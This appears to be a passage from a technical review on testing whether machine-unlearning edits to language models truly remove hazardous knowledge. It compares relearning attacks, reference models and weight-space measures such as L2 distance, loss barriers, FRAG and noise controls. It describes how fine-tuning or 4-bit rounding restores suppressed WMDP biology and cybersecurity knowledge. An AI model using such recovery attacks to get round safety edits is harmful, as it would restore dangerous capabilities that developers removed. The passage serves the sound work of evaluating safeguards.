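The pruned model's damaged utility makes its figures harder to interpret. Its utility started at 0.405, against 0.593 for the reference, and rose to 0.484 after one epoch. A damaged model may learn more slowly, which would understate the excess. But the attack also repaired general abilities, which may explain some of the rise in ES. The results also come from a single seed, so the excess of 0.052 after one epoch is much less certain than the 0.387 after ten.

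The reference model's score also depends on the attack settings. After one epoch with AdamW, it was 0.062 at a learning rate of 0.000005 and 0.135 at 0.00005. At 0.0001, RMU's score rose by 0.099 and the reference model's rose by 0.049, so about half of RMU's apparent recovery would have happened without any hidden knowledge. A tester therefore has to run each attack on the reference model too, with the same settings.

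### Independent facts in place of a retrained model

A developer with a large finished model usually can't afford to train it again without the forget set. Deeb and Roger avoided this retraining by using independent facts, which let a tester estimate the retrained model's score. Knowing when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain doesn't help a model date the release of Pac-Man, so a model that never learned either date should score about 25% on four-choice questions.

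They divided each set of facts into five parts of 157, applied unlearning to all five, fine-tuned the model on four and tested it on the last. The sets included dates of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP filtered for near-duplicate questions to keep the parts independent. The filtering left only 785 of 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, though most of those removed were false positives. The unlearning used plain sentences while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so the test did not repeat the format of the edit.

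Their main measure was the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the edited model after the attack ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same attack

Their figure of at least 88% for pretrained facts is this rate. It held for all three methods they tried, including RMU, at settings that reduced general accuracy by no more than 5%. These 2024 results are for Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and do not show how well newer methods work.

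Recovery rates are also easy to misread because a model can get a substantial one by guessing. If the original model scores 80% after the attack, a model that knows nothing and scores 25% has a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of 70.4%, which is 83% of the way from the guessing score to the original model's score. The conclusion that most of the information survived still holds, but the recovery rate overstates how much.

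The floor matters more in their fourth test, which used invented birthdays for invented people. Deeb and Roger first taught the model these birthdays by fine-tuning, then applied the same three methods. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two, which could be close to complete removal. They also attacked a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. That is a little above 25%, but the attack tries six learning rates and keeps the best of six epochs, so some of the difference is probably luck.

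An earlier version of the birthday test had given the opposite result, with the attack recovering the information for all three methods. In that version, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. The team found the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and removing them eliminated most of the recovery for two of the three methods. Even when a dataset is invented, researchers need to check that its facts are independent before relying on that assumption.

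The contrast with pretrained facts suggests that knowledge added by fine-tuning is easier to remove. Deeb and Roger suspect that such knowledge is stored more superficially in the model, though they tested only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, benchmarks like TOFU, which also teach their facts by fine-tuning, will tend to overstate how well unlearning methods work.

As a positive control, they also taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers until it scored 98%. They then froze that half, which still held the information, and applied unlearning to the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%.

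The method can still miss hidden knowledge. If an edit hides each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some facts may not uncover the others, and the model will look as though it had never learned them. The design also suits separate facts better than skills, because a skill such as writing code is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

### Filtered twins

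O'Brien and colleagues did retrain from scratch, using filtered data. Their filtered models are themselves a safeguard, but they can also serve as references for judging edits to the unfiltered model. The filtered and unfiltered models all have the same 6.9-billion-parameter architecture and were trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once.

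On the 868 biology questions chosen because they are hard to guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%. An otherwise identical model trained on strictly filtered data scored 34.7%, and another with a milder filter in the last stage of training scored 33.9%. A model that has missed nearly all the hazardous documents can therefore score about 9 points above the 25% expected from chance. A developer who expected successful unlearning to bring the score down to 25% would be setting a lower target than filtering achieves.

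The filtered models might have scored lower only because filtering had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, the team gave the unfiltered model and the mildly filtered twin about 99,000 extra practice questions, after removing those with flagged biological terms. Both improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed close to 10 points, so lack of practice does not explain the gap.

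The team then fine-tuned the models for two epochs on 24,453 hazardous-topic papers, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. This took around 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards. They ran the attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. In these first results, which predate a 2026 re-test of the models, the filtered models resisted the attack for its full length. The comparison models, made by applying Circuit Breakers to the unfiltered model, lost their resistance much sooner.

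Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text gives cleaner evidence about what knowledge remained after the edits. It quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. As in the CIFAR experiment, the attack did not supply the missing material and the reference models did not improve, so the edited model must still have had the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. That argument is plausible for an individual attacker, but weaker once somebody publishes a suitable dataset.

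A filtered twin is only an approximate reference. The strict filter discards every document with at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The twin may learn some of the forbidden material from the hazardous documents the filter misses, which would make an edited model's excess look too small. The filter also discards harmless biology, so an edit that removed only the hazardous facts would leave the model with more general biology than the twin. The edited model might relearn faster for that reason alone, which would make its excess look too large.

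Training a comparison model without the material is too expensive for most releases. Each full training run took about 15,600 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and the compute contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000. The computation required grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would need about a hundred times the computation.

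Developers could instead test their unlearning method on the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues released, and use its published filtered counterpart as the reference. This would test the method at only one model size and on a rather weak model. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it had less hazardous knowledge to remove than many models already available.

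### Small models and invented facts

Exact references are practical to train for small models, but results from small models may not carry over to larger or different ones. Siddiqui and colleagues report that their most resistant method on an 11-million-parameter network became vulnerable on a 21-million-parameter one with the same settings. Other researchers had found that quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory, can by itself restore unlearned knowledge in language models, but it restored nothing when Siddiqui and colleagues tried it on image classifiers. TAR also added no protection to the classifiers, although it had resisted some attacks in language models. Failing a comparison with a small reference therefore demonstrates a weakness in a method, but passing one is poor evidence of how the method would perform on a language model thousands of times larger.

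A developer can use made-up facts to compare the full-size model with one that never learned the material. The developer fine-tunes one copy on the made-up facts plus some ordinary text, and a second copy on the ordinary text alone. The developer then applies the planned unlearning method to the first copy and runs the same attack on both. This takes a few fine-tuning runs, and the second copy has never learned the facts. The birthday results suggest that the method should pass this test easily, because the model learned the facts late and in one place. A failure would therefore be strong evidence against the method. If the method passed, the developer would still need to test it on the real hazardous knowledge, for example by fine-tuning on some of the hazardous facts and testing on others that are independent of them.

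## Weight-space measures offered as evidence

The result of a relearning attack depends on its settings, and a fair search over them takes dozens of runs for each kind of attack. A successful attack also leaves the tester with a model whose dangerous knowledge has been restored. A reviewer deciding whether to release a model would therefore like a number computed directly from the weights before running any attacks.

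Researchers have proposed several weight-space measures as evidence that a safety edit will last. L2 distance measures how far the edit moved the weights. A loss barrier is a rise in loss along a path between the original model's weights and the edited model's. The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) scores whether the edit changed the weights that matter most for the forgotten material. All three compare the edited model with the original, so an outside reviewer can use them only if the developer shares the original. None measures the model's knowledge directly, so each is useful only to the extent that it predicts the results of real attacks.

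### L2 distance

L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, with one coordinate for every weight. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θᵤ for the edited ones, then

L2 = √( Σᵢ (θᵤ,ᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)² )

Two edits can have the same L2 distance from the original weights and nothing else in common. For example, changing one weight by 3 and another by 4 gives an L2 distance of 5, and so does changing a hundred weights by 0.5 each.

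After attacking image classifiers, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed that the distance an unlearning method moves the weights predicts how well it resists fine-tuning. They suspected that the vulnerable models had stayed so close to the original that a little fine-tuning could return them to it, and their measurements were consistent with this. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabeling had moved the weights very little, and fine-tuning restored almost all of the models' accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes. Two methods that fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights had moved the weights further and resisted the attacks better.

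The team then designed methods to increase the distance. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set and rewards the model for moving away from the original weights. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by fine-tuning on the retain set. Models trained with these two methods moved furthest from the original weights and resisted the attack best. After one epoch of repair, a Weight Distortion model recognised 43.5% of the forgotten aeroplanes, and the attack raised this to 61.1%. After one epoch of the ordinary weight-shrinking method, a model still recognised 100% of them.

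Deliberately changing the distance gives better evidence than observing a pattern, but it does not isolate distance as the cause. Weight Distortion adds noise that damages everything the model has learned, then retrains it on the retain set alone. The aeroplanes may stay forgotten because the noise destroyed what the model knew about them and the retraining did not restore it, in which case the large distance is a by-product. The most resistant methods were also the least accurate on ordinary test pictures. Weight Distortion scored about 86% before the attack, compared with 94% for the model after one epoch of weight shrinking.

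*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models. It compares its own method, REPO, with NPO and with DPO, a common way of training a model on preferred and rejected answers. REPO changed the weights much more than either and resisted relearning better. But its changes were particularly large from the middle of the network to the end, and a comparison of three methods isn't enough to determine whether the edit's size or location made the difference.

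### Loss barriers

The barrier test looks at models partway between the original and the edited one. For a number t between 0 and 1, the tester builds a mixture of the two:

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ₀ + t · θᵤ

At t = 0 this is the original, at t = 1 it is the edited model, and at t = 0.5 every weight is halfway between its two values. The tester runs each mixture on the same data and plots the loss. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, sample 16 evenly spaced values of t and define the height of a barrier as

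barrier = max over t of L(θ(t)) − max( L(θ₀), L(θᵤ) )

The barrier is the amount by which the worst mixture's loss exceeds that of the worse end model. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 and the edited model has a loss of 2.6. If every mixture's loss falls between those values, the barrier is zero and the models are linearly connected. If the halfway mixture is the worst and has a loss of 4.0, the barrier is 1.4.

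Earlier research found that linearly connected models tend to rely on similar features of their input. If an edited model is linearly connected to the original, the edit may be a slight change that fine-tuning can easily reverse. A loss barrier between the two would suggest that the edit made a deeper change to how the model works.

Siddiqui and colleagues applied this test to their classifiers and plotted accuracy, so a barrier appears as a dip. They found a barrier between the original model and the reference model retrained without the aeroplanes, even though both started training from the same random weights. The two weight-shrinking methods also produced barriers, but SCRUB did not. Up to this point, the barrier results agreed with the distance results.

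The team built a method, Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT), to create a barrier. It raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and edited models while keeping the edited model accurate on the retain set. CBFT produced a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted the attack less well than the two distance-based methods. The team concluded that L2 distance was the more reliable predictor of resistance. However, CBFT did resist strongly on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, so its weaker resistance may not be general.

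Cheng and Amiri mixed model weights along the line from original to unlearned language models. The mixtures stayed close to the original in behavior for a good part of the line, and strong forgetting set in only near particular points. The models lost the ability to recite text word for word before they lost knowledge of its content. If a model loses that knowledge only near the end of the line, fine-tuning needs to move the weights only a short way to restore it.

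They also interpolated linearly between the weights of unlearned models and those of models retrained without the forget set. On measures of forgetting, most of the unlearned models were not smoothly connected to the retrained ones, even where general utility was similar. The exceptions were the models unlearned with NPO. But models on the same smooth path can still differ in ways that matter. Along one path between two RMU models, the scores for memorised text hardly changed while a measure of privacy leakage swung between −100 and +100.

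### Edits that disappear in rounding

Research on quantization, the rounding of weights to save memory, gives another reason to think that small edits are fragile. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe the rounding of a block of weights to N bits as

Q(w) = s · round(w / s), with s = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where s is the step between neighbouring points on the grid of values that a rounded weight can take. In their example the largest weight in a block is 200, so a 4-bit grid has steps of 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. An edit that moves a weight from 3 to 9 disappears. On an 8-bit grid the steps are about 1.56, the two values round to different points, and the edit survives.

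If most weights round to the values they would have had without the edit, the rounded model is almost the same as a rounded copy of the original, including its knowledge. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) states that an edit to a weight vanishes when the old and new values lie in the same rounding interval. A tiny change can push a weight near the edge of an interval into the next one, so part of a small edit will usually survive.

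Zhang and colleagues tested this on MUSE, an unlearning benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with methods that include a term to protect utility kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but had 83% of it after 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. The table gives some of their results for the news articles. The scores measure how closely a model's answers match the correct ones, and the last column covers articles the model was meant to remember.

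| Model | Forgotten articles, full precision | Forgotten articles, 4-bit | Retained articles, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Never-learned reference | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 |
| NPO with a utility term | 36.6 | 53.7 | 33.3 |
| Gradient ascent without a utility term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rounding raised the NPO model's score from 36.6 to 53.7, almost exactly the score of the rounded original. The reference gained only 2.9 points, so rounding alone does not supply the missing answers, and the NPO model must still have had much of the knowledge. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set, passes the test only because the resulting model can no longer answer anything.

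Zhang and colleagues blame the low learning rates that unlearning methods use to protect utility. They propose using a higher learning rate only on the parts of the network most involved with the forget set. For one version of NPO on the Harry Potter books, this cut word-for-word recall after 4-bit rounding from 66.0 to zero. But combined with a version of gradient ascent, it cut the model's score on a test of truthful answers from 35.1 to 0.2, so a larger edit can severely damage the model's utility.

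Distance may not be the whole explanation. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, argue that unlearning often leaves a model in a narrow region of weight space where forgetting holds, and that a slight push in any of several directions takes it out again. They approximate the effect of a small change ΔW on the loss as

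L(W + ΔW) ≈ L(W) + gᵀΔW + ½ ΔWᵀHΔW

where g is the gradient and H describes the curvature, or how quickly the gradient itself changes. The same amount of rounding does more harm where the curvature is high. On this account an edited model could be a long way from the original and still be fragile. Their method simulates rounding during unlearning and edits only a few layers. With one version of gradient ascent, it lowered the score on forgotten news after 4-bit rounding from 50.1 to 28.3. But a model trained against rounding might pass a rounding test and still relearn quickly.

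Rounding also does not always restore forgotten knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits for its language-model unlearning method. Siddiqui and colleagues found no recovery in their image classifiers, even for SCRUB and Circuit Breakers, whose edits were small and easy to reverse by fine-tuning. As they lowered the precision, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes stayed the same until the classifiers broke down at around 8 bits. Most of the broken classifiers then labelled every picture an aeroplane and so scored 100% on the forgotten set, which a tester who checked only that score would have mistaken for complete recovery.

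The team suggests that language models are more vulnerable because they have far more parameters, on the order of 100 billion, so unlearning changes each one less. But the effect also appears in the models supplied with MUSE, which have only seven billion. Failing the rounding test is much more informative than passing it. If rounding brings the knowledge back, the model must still have had it, whereas SCRUB passed the test and then lost almost all its forgetting to ordinary fine-tuning.

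### Testing distance and barriers on language models

Chen and colleagues measured barriers on TOFU, using the Llama model with one billion parameters. Of the 46 edited models they examined that still worked, 42 had a barrier of exactly zero. These 42 came from the team's own Forget-Retain Pruning and from three dense methods (NPO, RMU and GradDiff), which change nearly every weight by a small amount. GradDiff raises the loss on forget data while lowering it on retain data. The other four models came from Selective Pruning, an earlier method that removes whole neurons, and had barriers of 0.076 to 0.387.

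The models with no barrier relearned to very different degrees. When the forget set was a tenth of the authors, an attack with forget and retain data raised extraction strength (ES) by 0.644 for RMU but only 0.059 for Forget-Retain Pruning. ES rose by 0.144 for Selective Pruning, the only method with a barrier. A reviewer who used barriers to choose among the methods would have picked Selective Pruning over Forget-Retain Pruning, which was more resistant.

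The definition of a barrier may be partly responsible. A successfully edited model already has a high loss on forget data, and there is a barrier only if a mixture of the edited and original models has an even higher loss. Mixing in some of the original model is more likely to lower that loss.

Distance at least varies between methods. The table gives the L2 distances and the results of the same attack, again for the one-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the authors forgotten. (The RMU and NPO models are not the ones in the earlier tables.)

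| Model | L2 distance from the original | Rise in ES after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never-learned reference | 3.255 | 0.010 |
| GradDiff | 0.773 | 0.430 |
| NPO | 1.065 | 0.300 |
| RMU | 1.264 | 0.644 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.1 | 0.144 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 111.3 | 0.059 |

The two pruning methods moved the weights about a hundred times as far as the dense methods, and their models recovered less. This seems to support the rule that moving the weights further makes a model safer. The gap in distance was similar in the other tests, which covered two model sizes and three sizes of forget set. In those tests, the gradient-based methods moved the weights by about 0.3 to 3, and pruning moved them by more than 110. Pruning moves the weights so far because setting a weight to zero changes it by its full size.

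However, the rule fails within each group. RMU moved the weights furthest of the three dense methods and showed the most recovery. Selective Pruning moved them further than Forget-Retain Pruning and also showed more recovery.

The reference model is a more serious problem for the rule, though its distance of 3.255 is best read as the result of a difference in fine-tuning alone. The two models share their pretraining, and the reference model's fine-tuning left out the forgotten authors. Spread over about a billion weights, the distance is a typical change of 0.0001 per weight. The TOFU figure can't be used to estimate how far apart two language models would be if one had missed the material throughout pretraining.

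Even with that limit, the reference model shows that, for facts added by fine-tuning, a model can lack the knowledge without being far from the original. It was never trained on the forgotten authors and was the slowest to learn them, yet it lies only 3.255 from the original. The Forget-Retain Pruning model is 34 times as far away and relearned them faster. Models at similar distances from the original can also respond very differently to the attack. On the Llama model with three billion parameters, NPO moved the weights by 2.559 and RMU by 3.082, but the attack raised ES by 0.339 for NPO and by 0.776 for RMU. Many different sets of weights lie at the same distance from the original, and most of the directions leading to them are unrelated to the forgotten authors.

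A reviewer couldn't set a fixed minimum distance for an edit to pass, because the distance depends on how many weights the model has and how large they are. RMU moved the weights of one 7-billion-parameter model by 4.7 and those of a 14-billion-parameter model by 26.3. A developer could also increase the distance without removing any knowledge, by adding random noise or by rescaling the weights in a way that leaves every output unchanged.

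### How FRAG works

Chen and colleagues designed FRAG to measure where an edit falls. It covers the linear layers of the network, where a grid of weights W turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. The weight Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i. The tester runs the original model on 128 short passages of forget text and 128 of retain text, and records the average size of each input. Call these xⱼᶠ for forget text and xⱼʳ for retain text. Every weight then gets two importance scores:

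Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · xⱼᶠ / (xⱼʳ + ε)

Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · xⱼʳ / (xⱼᶠ + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A weight has a high F if it is large and its input is much stronger on forget text than on retain text. It has a high R if it is large and its input is much stronger on retain text than on forget text.

Next, the tester squares the change the edit made to each weight and calls the result D. Cosine similarity measures how closely the pattern of changes matches each pattern of importance:

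cos(F, D) = Σ F·D / ( √(Σ F²) · √(Σ D²) )

The sums run over every weight in every layer covered. Since none of the numbers is negative, the result lies between 0, for no overlap, and 1, for identical proportions. FRAG is the difference between the two similarities:

FRAG = cos(F, D) − γ · cos(R, D)

The constant γ is set to 1. A high score means the edit mostly changed weights used more for forget data and largely avoided those used more for retain data.

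A layer with two weights, both equal to 1, shows how this differs from distance. Let the average inputs be (4, 1) on forget text and (1, 4) on retain text. Ignoring ε, the importance scores are F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4).

| Change to first weight | Change to second weight | L2 | cos(F, D) | cos(R, D) | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.062 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.062 | 0.998 | −0.94 |
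| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.062 | 0.94 |

Changing both weights gives the largest L2 distance but a FRAG of zero, because the edit changes the two kinds of weight equally. Changing only the first weight gives a smaller L2 distance and a FRAG near the maximum.

The last row shows that cosine similarity ignores size, so a change of 0.01 scores the same as a change of 1, even if 0.01 is far too small to remove anything. Squaring also discards the direction of the change, so doubling the first weight, which might strengthen the unwanted knowledge, scores the same as setting it to zero. The calculation uses the edited model's weights without running the model, so someone still has to check that the edit lowered the hazardous score and left the model working.

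Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, include a check on the size of the change in another attack-free measure. They estimate how sensitive a model's loss is to each weight, and compare the estimates before and after the edit on the forget set, closely related material the model should retain, and general text. If the change is below 1.5% on all three, they class the edit as having done nothing and do not interpret its pattern. A FRAG score needs a similar size check before anyone interprets it.

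Their results also depend heavily on the text used for comparison. When they applied RMU to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, sensitivity changed by 7.05% on hazardous text and by only 0.24% on Wikipedia text, which makes the edit look precise. But it changed by 6.04% (with a margin of error of 1.19 points) on related harmless text, so the edit hardly distinguished that text from hazardous text. FRAG could mislead in the same way if the retain text had little in common with the forget text.

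The argument that FRAG should predict relearning is based on how fine-tuning updates weights. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight Wᵢⱼ is an error signal from output i multiplied by the input xⱼ. If retain text leaves that input close to zero, fine-tuning on retain text will hardly move the weight, and a change the developer made there should survive. This explains resistance to an attacker who has only retain data. An attacker with forget data activates those inputs again, so the weights can move. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the argument considers only the immediate effect of a small step. The argument is weakest against the most important attackers, those trying to restore hazardous knowledge, because they have every reason to look for hazardous text.

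### How well FRAG predicts recovery

For this reason the team tested FRAG against the stronger attack, which used forget and retain data together. They tested 30 edited TOFU models that still worked, covering five methods, three forget-set sizes and two Llama sizes. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings and ignores the gaps between scores. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher-scoring models always recovered less, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

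| Models compared | FRAG | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.78 | −0.36 |
| 24, without Forget-Retain Pruning | −0.74 | −0.10 |

The second row is the fairer test, because Forget-Retain Pruning chooses which weights to remove using the same importance scores that FRAG rewards. Leaving that method out hardly changed the published result for FRAG but left L2 with almost no predictive value. Computing FRAG on one graphics card took 25 seconds for the one-billion-parameter model and about four minutes for one with 14 billion, a small fraction of the time the team's shortest attack needed.

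Most of FRAG's success comes from separating pruning from dense methods. For the smaller Llama, FRAG scores multiplied by 100 were between 2 and 3.3 for Forget-Retain Pruning, between 0.2 and 0.7 for Selective Pruning, and between −0.002 and 0.006 for all nine models from the dense methods. Yet the rises in ES for those nine models ranged from 0.079 to 0.644. The model with the lowest FRAG score among them recovered least, and the one with the highest score rose by 0.625, which is the opposite of what FRAG should predict. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks dense methods only coarsely. Dense methods include RMU and NPO, two widely used unlearning methods.

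The paper's correlations for FRAG also need checking, because the scores it lists for individual models do not reproduce them. With Forget-Retain Pruning excluded, the L2 correlations calculated from the listed scores are −0.36 for the smaller Llama and +0.13 for the larger, exactly as published. The same calculation for FRAG gives about −0.3 for each, but the paper reports −0.85 and −0.71. Rounding has left some of the listed FRAG scores tied, but breaking every tie in FRAG's favour only strengthens the correlations to −0.42 and −0.36.

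One possible explanation is that the published correlations used a different version of the score. Elsewhere the paper labels FRAG's importance term as the weight times its forget activation, without dividing by the retain activation. In the recalculated figures, FRAG does no better than L2 for the smaller model when Forget-Retain Pruning is left out, but it still does better for the larger one.

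The choice of importance term has a large effect. When the team replaced the original term with one based on squared gradients, the correlation on the 15 smaller models changed from −0.92 to +0.57. Two other replacements gave −0.79 and −0.84. The team compared these versions on the same 15 models they used to evaluate FRAG, so the best version's lead may be partly due to chance. A test on new models and new unlearning methods would show how much of it is.

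There is much less evidence on hazardous knowledge. The team scored edits on the WMDP cybersecurity questions for two models, but considered the results usable for only three methods on each. Zephyr-7B scored 44.6% before any edit. Forget-Retain Pruning, which had the highest FRAG, lowered this to 34.4%, and an attack with retain data raised it to 37.6%. With RMU, which had the lowest FRAG, the score rose from 27.0% to 42.4%. Selective Pruning was between them on FRAG, and its score hardly changed under attack, going from 41.4% to 40.7%, but it had removed only about 3 points. The FRAG ranking matches the order of the scores after the attack but not the order of the changes, because Selective Pruning had so little to recover that its score changed least.

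## Random noise and other matched control edits

Norm-matched noise is a set of random changes to the weights, scaled to the same L2 distance as the safety edit. Testers can use it to check a developer's claim that a safety edit will last because it moved the weights a long way. If the claim is right, the noise should last just as well. The noise is a control edit, which means it shares one property with the safety edit but lacks the part meant to remove the knowledge. If the noise scores as high as the safety edit on a test, the test is measuring the shared property and not removal.

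### Noise in a model with 14 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and an MLP part, which processes each position separately. The researchers added a random number to each MLP weight, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero. The distribution's standard deviation, σ, sets the typical size of a change. They left the attention weights alone and used no forget or retain data, so the noise could not single out hazardous knowledge.

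They made one noisy model with σ = 0.002 and another with σ = 0.004, and attacked both with one epoch of fine-tuning on retain data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the WMDP cybersecurity questions and on MMLU. It also includes some of the team's other edits to the same model for comparison.

| Model | Cyber before attack | Cyber after | MMLU before | MMLU after | L2 distance | FRAG × 100 |
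|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 | 79.2 | – | – |
| Noise, σ = 0.002 | 58.2 | 55.7 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 201.9 | 0.39 |
| Noise, σ = 0.004 | 56.2 | 53.5 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 403.8 | 0.39 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 | 70.7 | 443.4 | 9.20 |
| Selective Pruning | 51.5 | 51.3 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 464.1 | 3.15 |
| RMU | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 26.3 | 0.19 |
| GradDiff | 24.5 | 27.5 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 507.1 | 0.004 |

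The stronger noise moved the weights almost as far as Forget-Retain Pruning did. Neither model regained hazardous knowledge under attack. The noisy model's cybersecurity score fell by 2.7 points and the pruned model's by 1.2. A reviewer who looked only at distance and recovery would therefore rate the two edits about equally durable, with the noise perhaps slightly ahead.

The scores before the attack are very different. The unedited model scores 33.3 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Noise removed 2.1 of those points (6%), so the attack had almost nothing to restore, as with edit B in the invented example. Pruning removed 15.4 points (46%).

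The noisy models lost more than two points under attack while the unedited model lost only 0.2, and the reason for this is less clear. With one run of each, the difference could be chance. But MMLU rose slightly in both noisy models while the cybersecurity score fell, as would happen if training on retain data repaired general abilities but not cybersecurity knowledge.

The noise matches the pruning in weight distance but does less damage. Pruning lowered the MMLU score by 12 points, and the stronger noise lowered it by 4.8. Pruning could therefore have lowered the cybersecurity score simply by making the whole model worse. The noise results count somewhat against this explanation. At σ = 0.004, the cybersecurity score fell by 0.44 points for each point lost on MMLU, compared with 1.3 points for pruning. If the ratio for noise held at higher doses, noise that lowered MMLU by 12 points would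 lower the cybersecurity score by about 5 points, a third of the drop from pruning. But damage from noise does not grow in proportion to σ, since doubling σ almost quintupled the loss on MMLU, so only a run with stronger noise could settle the question.

The experiment covers one model, one random seed, two noise levels and one kind of attack. It provides a counterexample, which refutes the rule that a large distance and little recovery together indicate removal, but it doesn't show what noise typically does to other models. In a separate comparison on TOFU, Chen and colleagues included models with enough noise added to destroy their utility, and these models scored highest on L2 distance.

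### Matching the distance

The right value of σ follows from the definition of L2 distance. If εᵢ is the random change to weight i, the average value of εᵢ² is σ². Adding up n such squares gives about nσ², so

L2 = √( Σᵢ εᵢ² ) ≈ σ · √n

The published distances reveal how many weights received noise. At σ = 0.002 the distance was 201.9, so √n is about 100,950 and n is about 1.02 × 10¹⁰, or 10.2 billion MLP weights. At σ = 0.004 the formula gives 403.8, the distance the team measured. To match the 443.4 of Forget-Retain Pruning exactly, they would have needed

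σ = 443.4 / 100,950 ≈ 0.0044

With this many weights, a new random draw with the same σ would typically change a distance of 443.4 by only about 0.003, although the model's scores might vary more. Instead of using the formula, a tester can draw noise of any size, measure its length and multiply every change by the target distance divided by that length. The tester should measure the distance again after saving the model, because rounding can erase small changes.

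The same calculation for RMU gives a σ of about 0.00026, roughly an eighth of the weaker noise level in the experiment. That weaker noise lowered the cybersecurity score by only 0.1 points, so the matched noise for RMU would probably have no measurable effect. RMU itself lowered the score by 10.4 points and would easily beat this control, but the attack then restored 7.3 of those points. Beating norm-matched noise therefore shows that an edit's direction mattered, but not that the edit did more than suppress knowledge.

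Two edits can also have the same weight distance but spread the change very differently. At the team's standard setting, Forget-Retain Pruning sets 3% of the MLP weights to zero, which is about 306 million weights in this model. A distance of 443.4 implies that those weights had a typical size of 0.025 before they were removed. The matched noise would change all 10.2 billion MLP weights by a typical 0.0044. If the two edits behave differently, the reason could be which weights changed, or that pruning makes fewer and larger changes than noise does.

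A closer control for a pruning edit would also prune the model. For each weight the safety edit removes, the control would remove a different weight of nearly the same size from the same row, chosen without regard to the forget data. The two models would then have the same number of zeros in the same layers and almost the same L2 distance from the original, and would differ only in which weights were removed. Chen and colleagues did not run this control.

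Three simpler rules for choosing which 3% of the MLP weights to remove were also tested on the one-billion-parameter Llama model. One used the size of the weight alone, one multiplied the size by activity on forget text, and one multiplied it by the ratio of forget activity to retain activity. All three mostly removed large weights that the model needed for everything else, and its utility fell to zero. The weights moved by 215 to 236, about twice as far as with Forget-Retain Pruning, and extraction strength was 0.033 both before and after the attack. Judged only by distance and recovery, these would be the best edits of all, but the models no longer worked. Their extraction strength was also below the 0.060 of a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, which is itself a sign of damage.

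### FRAG scores for noise

FRAG, which measures whether an edit falls on weights used more for forget data than for retain data, separates noise from pruning. Both noisy models scored 0.39 and Forget-Retain Pruning scored 9.20 (all FRAG scores here are multiplied by 100). Because noise changes every MLP weight, it overlaps heavily with the weights that matter for forget data, with a cosine similarity of about 0.38, compared with 0.22 for pruning. But noise overlaps almost equally with the weights that matter for retain data, and FRAG subtracts that overlap, which removes nearly all of the noise score. Without the subtraction, FRAG would have ranked noise above pruning.

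The two noise levels score the same because FRAG ignores the size of an edit, so noise strong enough to destroy the model would also score about 0.39. This small score reflects a slight difference between the forget and retain patterns in this model.

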